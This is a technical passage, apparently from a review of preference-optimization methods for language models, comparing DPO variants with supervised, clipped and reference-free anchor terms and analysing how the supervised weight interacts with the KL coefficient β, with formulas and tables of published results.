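The gain is hard to attribute to exploration for two reasons. First, the bonus applied to rejected summaries, so it acted as an extra penalty on bad answers, and this penalty does not fade as the model learns a pair. A stronger penalty might help whether or not the model explores more. Second, PaLM2-XS was both the annotator and the judge, so a model that had learned to exploit its quirks would also score well.

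Other tests used training in rounds. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, which are how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to a GPT-4 baseline's, corrected for length. The iterative DPO baseline follows the same schedule without the bonus.

| Method and starting model | Round 1: DPO | Round 1: with bonus | Round 3: DPO | Round 3: with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
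| XPO, Llama-3-8B-Flow-SFT | 23.3% | 22.1% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| SELM, Zephyr-7B | 20.5% | 20.5% | 22.2% | 24.3% |
| SELM, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 30.9% | 31.1% | 33.2% | 34.7% |
| VPO, Zephyr-7B | 20.5% | 22.5% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

XPO and SELM end 1.5 to 2.1 points ahead. XPO starts behind, as one would expect if the benefits of exploration come late. But Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can shift win rates by 3 to 4 points, more than any difference in the table. They also tested grade-school maths (GSM8K), where iterative DPO fell from 77.8% after the first round to 72.9% after the third, while XPO fell only from 76.6% to 76.0%.

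VPO's advantage is gone by the third round. Cen and colleagues took the DPO scores from Zhang and colleagues and reported VPO's scores from the better of two ways of building pairs, which favors VPO. Their second-round scores for VPO, 21.84% with the length correction and 18.78% without, also match Zhang and colleagues' scores for SELM in the same round to two decimal places. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so one of the entries may be wrong.

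Zhang and colleagues found that with the bonus size set to α = 0.0001, the method behaved almost like plain DPO, while large values made the model too optimistic to be effective.

### The sign when training runs in rounds

Developers often train in rounds, each time fixing a dataset, optimizing the model on it, sampling new responses from the result and having those compared. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) lists Claude and the Llama models among the systems that validated this approach. The data are fixed within a round, which calls for the pessimistic sign, but grow across rounds, which calls for the optimistic one. Cen and colleagues' rule gives a sign for purely offline and purely online learning, but not for this mixture. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025), a tutorial whose first author also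 worked on VPO, presents the same two cases and mentions settings that combine a fixed dataset with new data as an active research topic that it does not cover.

One reading of the theory is that the sign should depend on how the model is used after the round. If it mainly produces responses for the next comparisons, its mistakes do little harm and are informative. If it goes to users, nobody will correct its overrated responses first, which again favors pessimism. That suggests a bonus in early rounds and a supervised term in the last. The experiments above did not test such a switch, since the three methods kept the bonus through the third and final round. Iterative RPO instead adds the supervised term in every round of its training on reasoning problems.

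A developer can also use one mechanism to keep the policy stable and another to decide which responses to compare. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) does this for Nash learning, which drops the Bradley-Terry reward and looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. Its algorithm, ENPO, adds a pessimistic supervised-style term to the preference loss even though new data keep arriving. To explore, it finds and samples from an adversarial opponent whose responses expose poorly covered parts of the problem. The paper proves a regret bound (a limit on the total shortfall over all rounds) without the exponential dependence on the KL coefficient that standard iterative Nash learning can have. A practical version, which approximates the theory's idealized search steps, beat the baselines on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the same amount of compute. Because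 the baselines are complete alternative methods, this result does not isolate the supervised term's contribution. But the design shows that online training can keep the term's sign if exploration comes from another source.

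## One-sided, clipped and reference-free forms of the term

The supervised term pushes up the likelihood of the chosen response with the same weight λ throughout training, however probable that response already is. Other methods limit when the term applies, weaken it gradually, or keep the chosen response from losing probability without using a supervised loss.

Their losses are easiest to compare by what one training step does to a single pair. The step moves the parameters along c⁺g⁺ − c⁻g⁻, where c⁺ is the pull on the chosen response and c⁻ the push against the rejected one. By the gradient condition given earlier, a small step does not lower the chosen response's log-probability as long as

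c⁺/c⁻ ≥ ρ

where ρ = g⁺·g⁻/‖g⁺‖². In plain DPO both coefficients equal βσ(−m), so the ratio is always 1. The supervised term raises it to 1 + λ/(βσ(−m)), which grows as the model learns the pair.

### Early forms of the term

Mixing supervised learning into preference training predates DPO. Shi and colleagues trace one version to Ouyang and colleagues (2022), who suggested adding pretraining data to reinforcement learning from human feedback so that the model's scores on standard language benchmarks would drop less.

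In May 2023, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues published *SLiC-HF*, which adds a cross-entropy regularizer (another name for the supervised loss) to a hinge loss on comparisons:

L_SLiC = max(0, δ − log π(y⁺ | x) + log π(y⁻ | x)) − λ log π(y_t | x)

The hinge term contributes no gradient for a pair once the log-probability gap reaches δ, but the regularizer always does. Its target y_t can be an answer from the supervised fine-tuning data, so it need not be either response in the pair.

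Haoran Xu and colleagues (2024) developed *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (CPO) for machine translation. It drops the reference policy from the DPO loss and adds a supervised loss on the chosen response:

L_CPO = −log σ(β log π(y⁺ | x) − β log π(y⁻ | x)) − λ log π(y⁺ | x)

With Δ for the gap log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x), the pull on the chosen response is βσ(−βΔ) + λ.

*ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) reverses the roles. It trains a model in one stage, with supervised fine-tuning as the main loss and the comparison as an addition of weight w:

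L_ORPO = −log p⁺ − w · log σ(log(odds(p⁺)/odds(p⁻)))

Here p is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, with p⁺ for the preferred response and p⁻ for the rejected one, and odds(p) = p/(1 − p). The gradient of the loss with respect to log p⁺ has magnitude 1 + w · σ(−log(odds(p⁺)/odds(p⁻)))/(1 − p⁺), where w is the weight on the comparison term. If p⁺ is 0.5, p⁻ is 0.4 and w is 0.1, the supervised loss contributes 1 and the comparison contributes 0.08.

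Shortly afterwards, in April 2024, Pang and colleagues combined the term with DPO in Iterative RPO. Liu and colleagues published the worst-case interpretation a month later.

### When the supervised term is the only anchor

SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO have no reference policy, so their preference losses don't discourage a model from moving far from where it started. Only the supervised term can keep the model near its starting point, and it does so only if the model has already learned the anchor data.

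CPO's preference loss is DPO with a reference policy that gives every response the same probability. The worst-case derivation still applies formally, but the corresponding KL penalty would keep the policy close to random text, so it would not protect against overoptimization.

Dropping the reference also changes which pairs get the strongest preference pull. Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one 200, with an average log-probability of −1 per token in both. The gap Δ is then −100, and with β = 0.1 the preference pull starts near its maximum of 0.1. If the lengths are swapped, it starts near zero. DPO starts both pairs at 0.05, because the reference policy's log-probabilities cancel the difference in length. ORPO avoids the problem by averaging log-probabilities over tokens, as does SimPO (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), which has neither a reference policy nor a supervised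 term.

Preference training without an anchor can still work over a short run, as SimPO shows. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with several methods on UltraFeedback for one epoch. The table gives the models' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Starting model | DPO | SLiC-HF | CPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
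| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on UltraChat | 22.6% | 11.6% | 13.1% | 27.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35.1% | 32.4% | 34.9% | 38.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on UltraChat | 24.3% | 19.8% | 22.3% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.9% | 36.7% | 38.1% | 46.0% |

SimPO always scored above DPO, and the two methods anchored only by a supervised term always scored below it. CPO did beat DPO on raw win rate for two of the four models, which suggests that it produced longer answers. These comparisons are between whole methods, so they do not isolate the effect of the supervised term. The small learning rates, at most 10⁻⁶ in the runs that Yuan and colleagues trained themselves, also limit how far any method can drift.

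Weaker models may need an anchor more than stronger ones. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) found that SimPO raised the score of OLMo-7B-SFT, an open research model, from 4.5% to only 5.2% on the same benchmark. This was their best result for the model, and it came from the smallest learning rate, margin and β they tried.

### A floor at the reference level

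*Smaug* (Pal and colleagues, 2024) introduced DPO-Positive, which penalizes a chosen response only if it has become less probable than under the reference policy. Write r⁺ and r⁻ for the implied rewards of the two responses and μ for the penalty's weight. The loss is

L_DPOP = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻ − μ · max(0, −r⁺))

When r⁺ is zero or higher, the loss is the same as DPO. When r⁺ is negative, the quantity inside σ becomes m′ = (1 + μ)r⁺ − r⁻. The loss then pushes the rejected response down with strength βσ(−m′) and pushes the chosen response up 1 + μ times as strongly.

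Below the floor, the ratio c⁺/c⁻ is thus 1 + μ for any β and any margin. A weight of μ ≥ ρ − 1 is enough to stop the pair's own updates from lowering the chosen response's likelihood further. By contrast, the λ needed for a supervised term depends on β and the current margin.

DPO-Positive's formula contains a condition, although Im and colleagues group it with the supervised term as methods that raise likelihoods unconditionally. The two losses behave differently on the same pair. The comparison below uses the reference probabilities with which Cho and colleagues mapped these losses, 0.4 for the chosen response and 0.1 for the rejected one, and sets β = 1, λ = 0.1 and μ = 1. Each cell gives the pull on the chosen response followed by the push against the rejected one.

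| Chosen and rejected probability now | DPO | DPO + supervised term | DPO-Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.1 (start) | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 0.8 and 0.01 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.15, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05 |
| 0.2 and 0.01 | 0.17, 0.17 | 0.27, 0.17 | 0.57, 0.29 |
| 0.04 and 0.0001 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11, 0.01 | 0.18, 0.09 |

In the second row, the model has learned the pair and doubled the chosen response's probability. DPO-Positive adds nothing, but the supervised term still pulls twice as hard as the preference loss and will keep pulling until the probability reaches 1. In the third row, the chosen response's probability has halved, and DPO-Positive pulls on it more than twice as hard as the supervised term.

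The fourth row shows a weakness of the floor. The chosen response has lost 90% of its probability, but DPO-Positive's pull is weaker than in the third row because the rejected response has fallen even further. The penalty is inside the same logistic function as the comparison, so a sufficiently unlikely rejected response can outweigh it. Cho and colleagues also point out that the loss still reaches its minimum when the rejected response has zero probability and the chosen one has any positive probability.

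The pair's own updates still keep a ratio of 2, but DPO-Positive can do little by then to reverse a fall that other pairs cause. If ρ is 3, a μ of 1 is also too small at every stage. For that pair, the supervised term is too small in the first and third rows, where its ratio is 1.2 and 1.6, but large enough in the second and fourth, where the ratio is 3.1 and 11.

Cho and colleagues compared the two anchors in a toy model with four prompts and four possible responses to each. On one prompt, DPO-Positive left the chosen response almost exactly at its reference probability, and it failed to suppress some responses outside the data. DPO with a supervised term made the chosen responses more likely and suppressed the others.

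A supervised term that raises the chosen responses' likelihood regardless of the reference model can also go too far. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. With a supervised weight of 1, the chosen responses' probabilities approached 100% and the KL divergence from the reference grew large, while DPO-Positive raised the chosen responses' likelihood and stayed close to the reference. Training for 100 epochs on a few hundred pairs invites memorization, so the run shows the term's effect under prolonged training rather than in a normal one-epoch run.

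### Anchors that fade

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2024) falls between the two. Yuan and colleagues describe its method, APO, as keeping DPO's form and adding explicit constraints on how far the absolute likelihood of the chosen or rejected response drifts. The pull of its anchor saturates. A simple anchor with this property is −log σ(r⁺), which pulls on the chosen response with strength βσ(−r⁺). This strength is β/2 at the reference level, rises toward β as the response loses probability, and falls toward zero as it gains probability.

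Unlike DPO-Positive's penalty, this anchor is outside the preference loss, so a very unlikely rejected response cannot cancel it. With a weight of 0.2, its pull on the pair in the table starts at 0.10, equal to the supervised term's. It falls to 0.07 in the second row and rises to 0.18 in the fourth, while the supervised term's pull stays at 0.10.

Shi and colleagues use a similar form in their experiments with the hinge loss. They add α · log(1 + exp(1 − log(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)))), which they describe as a regularizer in line with SLiC-HF, although the original SLiC-HF regularizer has no reference policy. The gradient of this term with respect to log π(y⁺ | x) has magnitude α · σ(1 − log(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x))). This is 0.73α when the chosen response is as probable as under the reference policy, and falls to 0.5α when it is e times as probable.

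How much such an anchor fades depends on whether the code averages or sums log-probabilities over tokens. Shi and colleagues averaged them in their hinge runs. If the regularizer does the same, its pull stays between 0.71α and 0.75α even when the average changes by 0.1, which is a large change for a whole response. The pull is then nearly constant, much like that of an ordinary supervised loss. If the code instead sums over 400 tokens, the same change becomes 40, and the pull is either almost exactly α or practically zero.

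### Bounding the push against the rejected response

The remaining methods protect the chosen response by changing other parts of the loss. Cho and colleagues' Bounded-DPO (BDPO, 2025) replaces π(y⁻ | x) in the DPO loss with a mixture

π_mix(y⁻ | x) = τ π(y⁻ | x) + (1 − τ) π_ref(y⁻ | x)

where τ lies between 0 and 1. (They write λ for τ.) However unlikely the rejected response becomes, the mixture cannot fall below (1 − τ) times its reference probability. The model can therefore no longer minimize the loss by lowering the rejected response alone.

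In BDPO, the push against the rejected response, c⁻, equals the pull on the chosen one, c⁺, multiplied by τπ(y⁻ | x)/π_mix(y⁻ | x). With τ = ½, the ratio c⁺/c⁻ starts at 2 and rises to 11 once the rejected response has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability. In the last row of the table, BDPO's pull on the chosen response would be 0.83, compared with 0.01 for DPO.

Once the rejected response is very unlikely, the loss reduces to

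−log σ(r⁺ + β log(1/(1 − τ)))

which is a saturating anchor with a small shift. That probably explains why, as Cho and colleagues observed, BDPO lowered the supervised loss on the training set without containing it.

They also prove that if every step lowers the BDPO loss on a pair, the chosen response keeps at least 1 − τ times its reference probability. Their theorem covers a single pair, but the logistic loss is convex, so a similar limit holds for the average. As long as the average loss does not exceed its starting value of log 2, the chosen responses' average log-probability cannot fall by more than log(1/(1 − τ)). At τ = ½ this limit is 0.69, and a supervised term needs λ = 1 to guarantee the same.

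Cho and colleagues tested BDPO as a replacement for the supervised term and did not combine the two. The table shows scores on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows 541 verifiable instructions, and on GSM8K.

| Method | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO + supervised term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
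| BDPO (τ = ½) | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

On the smaller model, SLiC-HF and ORPO scored 25.71 and 25.81 on IFEval, close to DPO with a supervised term. BDPO led in all three columns, but Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once. With 541 prompts and a score near 26, sampling error alone is nearly two points, more than the gap between BDPO and DPO with a supervised term. Their ablation gives stronger evidence for BDPO, which beat DPO at every τ they tried and did best at τ = ½.

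Another way to strengthen the pull is to replace the KL penalty from which DPO derives its implied reward. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows that DPO's loss also results from a penalty that covers only the responses in the data. Under that penalty, responses in the data lose probability by a factor of at least e (about 2.7) if some response outside the data has a reward at least as high. The paper's alternative, SquaredPO, changes the implied reward from β log z to β(log z)/z, where z = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x).

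Dividing by z acts like a larger β for a response whose probability has fallen. At z = ½, the slope of the implied reward with respect to log z is 3.4 times its value at z = 1. The slope reaches zero at z = e and is negative beyond that, so the loss pushes the chosen response's probability back down. SquaredPO therefore limits how far this probability rises as well as how far it falls, and it replaces the supervised term without adding a separate loss. Pipano and colleagues report that on Llama-3-8B-Instruct it reduced the drop in probability and resisted overoptimization better than DPO, while performing competitively on benchmarks.

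### Preserving the probability of the pair

Im and colleagues penalize any change in the combined probability of the two responses. To keep the penalty from depending on length, they use p, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and add

ν · (log((p⁺ + p⁻)/(p⁺_ref + p⁻_ref)))²

to a version of DPO that also averages over tokens. They call the result N-DPO. If the pair's total has fallen, the penalty pulls both responses up; if it has risen, the penalty pushes both down.

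Without averaging over tokens, this amounts to a neutral assumption about responses nobody compared. In the earlier example, where the reference probabilities of a, b and c are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, a policy that learns the preference and keeps the pair's total fixed gives a 90% and c 10%. If a is worth 1, this policy averages 0.9 when c is worth 0 and 1.1 when c is worth 2. The policy with the supervised term never answers c, so it averages 1 in both cases. Token averages do not add up to one over all responses, so the actual penalty only approximates this behaviour.

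N-DPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 for all three models that Im and colleagues trained, by 0.9 to 3.3 points on the length-controlled measure. But N-DPO also differs from DPO in averaging over tokens. Their ablation isolates the penalty by setting ν to zero, which lowered the scores by only 0.7 to 1.9 points. The N-DPO score for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is 24.97% in the main comparison and 29.41% in the ablation, a larger difference than any effect they measured for the penalty.

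The penalty's strength is consistent with a small effect. The settings for the Llama model were ν = 0.025 and β = 3. If p started equal for both responses and then fell by 10% for each, the penalty would pull on the chosen response about 0.2% as strongly as the preference loss does at the start of training.

They also found that a few tokens account for most of the fall in log-probability. In DPO-trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, the 4.9% of tokens whose log-probability fell by more than 2 accounted for about two-thirds of the net fall, going by their averages. A response-level floor such as DPO-Positive's does not prevent this, because gains on many tokens can offset a collapse on one.

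Im and colleagues say that their penalty reduces such outliers. Their plots for Llama support this, but their tables for Mistral and OLMo do not. The average log-probability per token fell by 0.48 under N-DPO and 0.30 under DPO for Mistral, and by 0.38 and 0.16 for OLMo. The N-DPO runs used learning rates about three times higher, which may explain the larger falls, but the penalty did not prevent them.

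In the same study, DPO with a supervised term had a length-controlled win rate of only 4.1% on Llama, against 18.8% for the untrained starting model. Im and colleagues do not give the weight they used, and two of their tables give different results, 76.4% and 93.5%, for this method and model on the older AlpacaEval benchmark. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how a well-tuned supervised term would perform. They tested N-DPO as an alternative to the term, not in combination with it.

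### Clipping the reference margin

The Hybrid-DPO (HyPO) objective of Yuan and colleagues addresses a different fault. DPO judges a pair by how much the model has improved on the reference policy, so its preference weight can fade while the model still ranks the responses wrongly. Write Δ_ref for the reference policy's log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses. HyPO raises negative values of this gap to zero:

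L_HyPO = −log σ(β(Δ − max(0, Δ_ref)))

HyPO's preference loss equals DPO's when the reference policy favors the chosen response. When the reference favors the rejected response, HyPO ignores it and the loss equals CPO's preference loss. In an example from Yuan and colleagues with β = 1, Δ_ref = −3 and Δ = −1, the model still prefers the rejected response, but DPO's weight on the pair has dropped to 0.12, compared with 0.73 for HyPO.

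About 45% of the pairs in UltraFeedback have a negative Δ_ref even under a Llama-3-8B model already trained with SimPO. Some of these pairs may be mislabelled, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO could then amplify the noise, because it always favours the label over the reference.

They report an average relative improvement of 41% over DPO, but the full version of their method also uses a SimPO-trained model as its reference and adds a fixed margin that the chosen response must exceed. On Llama-3-8B, the full version raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 24.3% to 34.7%. Clipping alone raised it to 28.8%, about 43% of that gain, and beat DPO with a supervised term whose weight Yuan and colleagues had tuned.

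Clipping does not keep the chosen response's probability from falling. It multiplies c⁺ and c⁻ by the same factor, so their ratio remains 1, and on a pair with ρ above 1 that probability falls faster than under DPO. The supervised term and HyPO are therefore complementary, though Yuan and colleagues compared them only as alternatives. Combining them might require a larger λ than DPO does. In the example above, with ρ = 1.5, DPO needs λ of at least 0.06 to keep the chosen response's probability from falling, and HyPO needs 0.37.

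## The weight of the term and its interaction with the KL coefficient

When a supervised term is added to DPO, the effect of its weight λ depends on the KL coefficient β, and vice versa. Published weights range from 0.005 to 1, but much of that spread comes from differences in units and in β, so it shrinks considerably when the weights are converted to a common scale.

### What β does to the preference loss

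Let u be the log-ratio gap of a pair: how much more log-probability the chosen response has gained over the reference policy than the rejected one has. The implied reward margin m is then βu, and DPO pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down with strength

βσ(−βu)

The β outside the logistic function scales the gradient with respect to the gap u, and the β inside sets how large the gap must be before the pair has little further effect on training. The gradient falls to a tenth of its value at u = 0 when βu is about 2.94, which is a gap of about 29 if β is 0.1 and 294 if β is 0.01.

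The log-probability of a whole response may change by only tens of points during a run, as in the curves that Liu and colleagues plot. At β = 0.01, DPO's push therefore hardly fades, and at a gap of 40 it still has 80% of its starting strength. DPO with such a small β is close to the unweighted loss, which Rafailov and colleagues say can make a model degenerate.

β also sets how far inconsistent labels can move the policy. If annotators prefer a to b in three comparisons out of four, the DPO loss is lowest when the odds of a against b are 3^(1/β) times their value under the reference policy. That factor is 3 when β is 1 and about 59,000 when β is 0.1.

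Readers who compare papers should use the printed loss, rather than the description, to interpret β. For example, Yuan and colleagues describe β as the inverse of the KL coefficient, but β multiplies the log-ratios in their loss, so it is the coefficient itself.

### Size and direction of the gradient

Liu and colleagues claim that β changes only the size of the gradient. This is true for a single pair. It is also true for a whole batch at the first step, because every margin is then zero and every pair has the same weight, β/2.

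Once the log-ratio gaps differ between pairs, β also changes the direction of the batch gradient. If one pair has a gap of 0 and another has a gap of 40, their shares of the total weight are 55% and 45% at β = 0.01, but 97% and 3% at β = 0.1. Because the two pairs generally push the parameters in different directions, changing their shares changes the direction of the sum. A larger β concentrates training on pairs the model has not yet learned, and most of all on pairs where it has moved the wrong way, some of which will be mislabelled.

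Because of the optimizer, this reweighting matters more than the change in size. Every group whose weights appear in this section used Adam or AdamW, which divide each parameter's step by a running estimate of its gradient's size. Multiplying the whole loss by a constant therefore leaves the steps almost unchanged. In plain DPO, Adam largely cancels the scaling that Liu and colleagues describe, leaving β's effect on how much each pair counts. For the same reason, only the ratio between the two losses matters in the combined loss.

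A narrower version of their claim holds. For any β, DPO's batch gradient is a weighted sum of differences g⁺ − g⁻, one for each pair. The supervised term adds multiples of g⁺ alone, which changing β cannot reproduce in general. In the model with a separate logit for each response, for example, a DPO step comparing a with b never changes the logit of c at any β, but a supervised step on a lowers it.

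### Tying the weight to β

On the chosen response, the supervised pull is the following fraction of the preference pull:

λ / (βσ(−βu))

If λ = ηβ, as in Liu and colleagues' theory, this becomes η/σ(−βu), and β affects it only through the logistic weight. If λ is fixed, β also affects it directly. The table compares the two choices for η = 0.005 and λ = 0.0005, which give the same λ at β = 0.1.

| Supervised pull as a share of the preference pull | β = 0.1, gap 0 | β = 0.1, gap 40 | β = 0.01, gap 0 | β = 0.01, gap 40 |
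|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = ηβ | 1% | 28% | 1% | 1.2% |
| λ fixed | 1% | 28% | 10% | 12% |

With λ fixed, cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the supervised term ten times as strong relative to the preference loss at the start of training. At a gap of 40, however, the supervised term's share is lower with the smaller β, 12% against 28%. By then the DPO gradient has nearly vanished at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.01 it is still close to its starting value. For a given gap u, the preference gradient is largest when βu is about 1.28, so a small cut in β raises the supervised term's share on pairs whose margin βu is below 1.28 and lowers it on pairs above.

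With λ = ηβ, the starting share is 2η at any β. The quantity ρ measures how strongly lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the chosen one's. At a share of s, the pair's own update does not lower the chosen response's probability if ρ is at most 1 + s. Setting λ in proportion to β therefore lets a developer vary β without changing how many pairs the term protects at the first step, although a smaller β still delays the point at which the term outweighs the preference loss.

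When the supervised term's weight is fixed, changing the KL coefficient β also changes the term's relative strength. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tried β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and settled on a weight of 1 for the token-averaged supervised loss. If the weight stays at 1 across that range, the supervised term's starting share for a 300-token answer falls twentyfold, from 13% at the lowest β to 0.7% at the highest.

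### Two divergences with different targets

The supervised term pulls the policy toward the anchor data through the forward KL, which is large when the policy rarely produces outputs that the data contain. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), runs in the opposite direction. It is often called the reverse KL and is large when the policy produces outputs the reference rarely would.

The KL penalty and the supervised term can penalize the same policy very differently, even when both have the reference policy as their target. Suppose the reference policy splits evenly among four kinds of answer, and the anchor data are samples from it. A policy that always gives the best kind has a reverse KL of log 4, about 1.4, but its forward KL is infinite because it never produces the other three. Small values of β allow DPO to concentrate in this way, and the supervised term counteracts this.

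Inconsistent labels create the same tension. Return to annotators who prefer a to b three times out of four, with a reference policy that splits evenly between them, no other responses, and β = 0.1. If the anchor data are the chosen responses, 75% of them are a and 25% are b. The policy that minimizes the combined loss answers a with these probabilities:

| λ | Probability of a |
|---|---|
| 0 (DPO alone) | 99.998% |
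| 0.0005 | 99.998% |
| 0.1 | 93.4% |
| 1 | 77.2% |
| Very large | 75% |

In this example, 75% of annotators prefer response a. The supervised term reproduces that split, while DPO with a small β makes the policy choose a almost every time. Under the Bradley-Terry model a is the better response, so a large weight λ on the supervised term lowers expected reward. When β is 1, the two terms agree, because DPO alone also assigns a probability of 75% to a.

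The target can also differ. In Pang and colleagues' method, most chosen responses are the reference model's own correct answers. If that model solves a problem 56% of the time, roughly their starting model's accuracy on grade-school maths, then a policy that reproduces only the correct answers has a reverse KL of log(1/0.56), or about 0.6. With β = 0.1, the usual objective subtracts 0.06 reward points for this divergence, so it barely penalizes perfect imitation of those answers.

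When a stronger model wrote the anchor data, the supervised term can conflict with the KL penalty. Suppose each token's log-probability is on average 0.3 lower under the reference policy than under the stronger model. The difference over a 300-token response is 90, so a policy that imitated the stronger model exactly would incur a KL penalty of 9 reward points at β = 0.1. A three-point advantage already wins 95% of comparisons, so the usual objective would not favor exact imitation, but the supervised term still pushes the policy toward it.

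DPO does little to enforce the KL penalty during training, because its loss stays the same when both responses become more probable by the same factor. Only the supervised term acts on such shared increases, so even a small weight on it can move the model far if training continues. That may explain the drift in Cho and colleagues' run of 100 epochs. With one epoch and a small learning rate, training usually stops long before the model moves that far.

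### Summed and averaged log-probabilities

A weight w on the token-averaged supervised loss is equivalent to a weight λ = w/T on the summed loss for an answer of T tokens, so shorter answers get a larger λ. With w = 1 and β = 0.1, the supervised pull at the start of training is 40% of the preference pull for a 50-token answer, 6.7% for 300 tokens and 2% for 1,000 tokens.

In an appendix on maths and coding, Liu and colleagues average the supervised loss over tokens to balance it between shorter and longer responses. This equalizes the size of the loss but protects long responses less than short ones, because the preference loss in DPO uses sums and its push does not shrink as the response gets longer. If the code instead divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch, every response has the same λ, which is w divided by the average response length.

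Papers do not always say whether they sum or average the supervised loss over tokens, but the size of the loss usually shows which. Yuan and colleagues write the loss as a plain log-probability, but report that at a weight of 0.5 the supervised term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. The DPO loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69, so the supervised loss before weighting must have been about 1.4. They must have averaged over tokens, because a sum over a few hundred tokens would be in the hundreds unless the model had almost memorized each answer.

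They used that observation to set the top of their search range, reasoning that a regularizer should not dominate the preference loss. But two terms with equal losses can have different gradients. With 300 tokens and β = 0.01, a token-averaged weight of 0.5 gives the supervised term a third of the preference term's gradient at the start of training, and the two gradients are equal at a weight of 1.5. The low upper limit probably did no harm, because the best weight they found was 0.03.

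### Published weights in common units

The table converts the weights assuming a 300-token response. The last column gives 2λ/β, the supervised pull on the chosen response as a share of the preference pull at the first step.

| Run | Weight as published | β | λ | Token-averaged weight | Starting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Mistral | η = 0.005, summed | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.015 | 1% |
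| Liu and colleagues, Gemma | η = 0.005, summed | 0.05 | 0.00025 | 0.075 | 1% |
| Liu and colleagues, Gemma, maths and coding | 0.2, averaged | 0.5 | 0.00067 | 0.2 | 0.3% |
| Yuan and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, best of five | 0.03, averaged | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 2% |
| Pang and colleagues, Llama-2-70B-chat, grade-school maths | 1, averaged | 0.1 | 0.0033 | 1 | 6.7% |

The nominal weights of Yuan and colleagues and of Pang and colleagues differ by a factor of 33, but their starting shares differ by a factor of only about 3. Most of the apparent disagreement comes from their different values of β. Length may explain part of the rest, since a term averaged over tokens has a stronger effect if the maths solutions are shorter than 300 tokens.

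Three of the β values are inferred. Liu and colleagues give η = 0.005 for both models in their text, but their training tables list "eta" as 0.01 for Mistral, 0.05 for Gemma, and 0.5 for the maths and coding runs. These entries are almost certainly β under the wrong label, because the tables have no row for β and the last one also covers plain DPO, which has no η. The value 0.01 also matches the β that Yuan and colleagues took from the recipe for Zephyr, the model whose training Liu and colleagues copied for their Mistral run.

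The value 0.005 in the Mistral run is more plausibly the factor η than the full weight λ on summed log-probabilities. Liu and colleagues' formula multiplies η by β, so the supervised pull would start at 1% of the preference pull. If 0.005 were λ, the two would start out equal. The result of Yuan and colleagues on the same dataset also supports reading it as η. That reading gives a token-averaged weight of 0.015, within a factor of two of their best value, while reading it as λ gives 1.5, three times the largest weight they tried.

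The Mistral run used β = 0.01, which made the supervised term even weaker than the earlier examples with β = 0.1 suggest. Its pull equals that of the DPO term at a log-ratio gap of about 530, compared with 53 at β = 0.1, and an ordinary run is unlikely to reach a gap of 530 on many pairs. The chosen responses still kept a notably higher probability than under plain DPO, so the effect must depend on the cancellation within pairs or the reinforcement between similar responses discussed earlier.

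Yuan and colleagues do not state which β they used for their sweep, so the value in their row is inferred. Their sweep table repeats the agreement rates of 55.9% and 60.4% from an earlier comparison between DPO and HyPO that used β = 0.01.

Adam removes the overall scale of the loss, so the weights in the TRL documentation's example (1.0 for the supervised loss and 0.8 for DPO) are equivalent to a supervised weight of 1.25 and a DPO weight of 1. With β = 0.1 and the supervised loss averaged over 300 tokens, the supervised term would start at about 8% of the strength of the DPO term, near the top of the published range. With β = 0.01 it would start at 83%, so copying the example without checking β can make the supervised term about half of the training signal.

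Shi and colleagues say that Llama 3.1's developers used a fixed weight. They suggest adjusting it during training instead, based on the warning signs described below, but they did not test this.

### Choosing a weight

None of these groups derived its weight from theory. All three searched a grid or compared results on held-out data.

Pang and colleagues tried weights of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 in their first training round. They kept the best value, 1, for later rounds and two other tasks, so it is unclear whether 1 was still the best value there. Yuan and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. In both searches the best value lay inside the grid, so both ranges seem to have been wide enough. However, both groups report only the best value, so it is unknown how quickly quality falls on either side of it.

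A search that avoids the problems above could run as follows.

1. Train with plain DPO first, saving checkpoints, and log the per-token log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses on held-out pairs. Have a judge compare the outputs at each checkpoint. If quality peaks early and then falls, stopping at the peak is the baseline that a supervised term has to beat.
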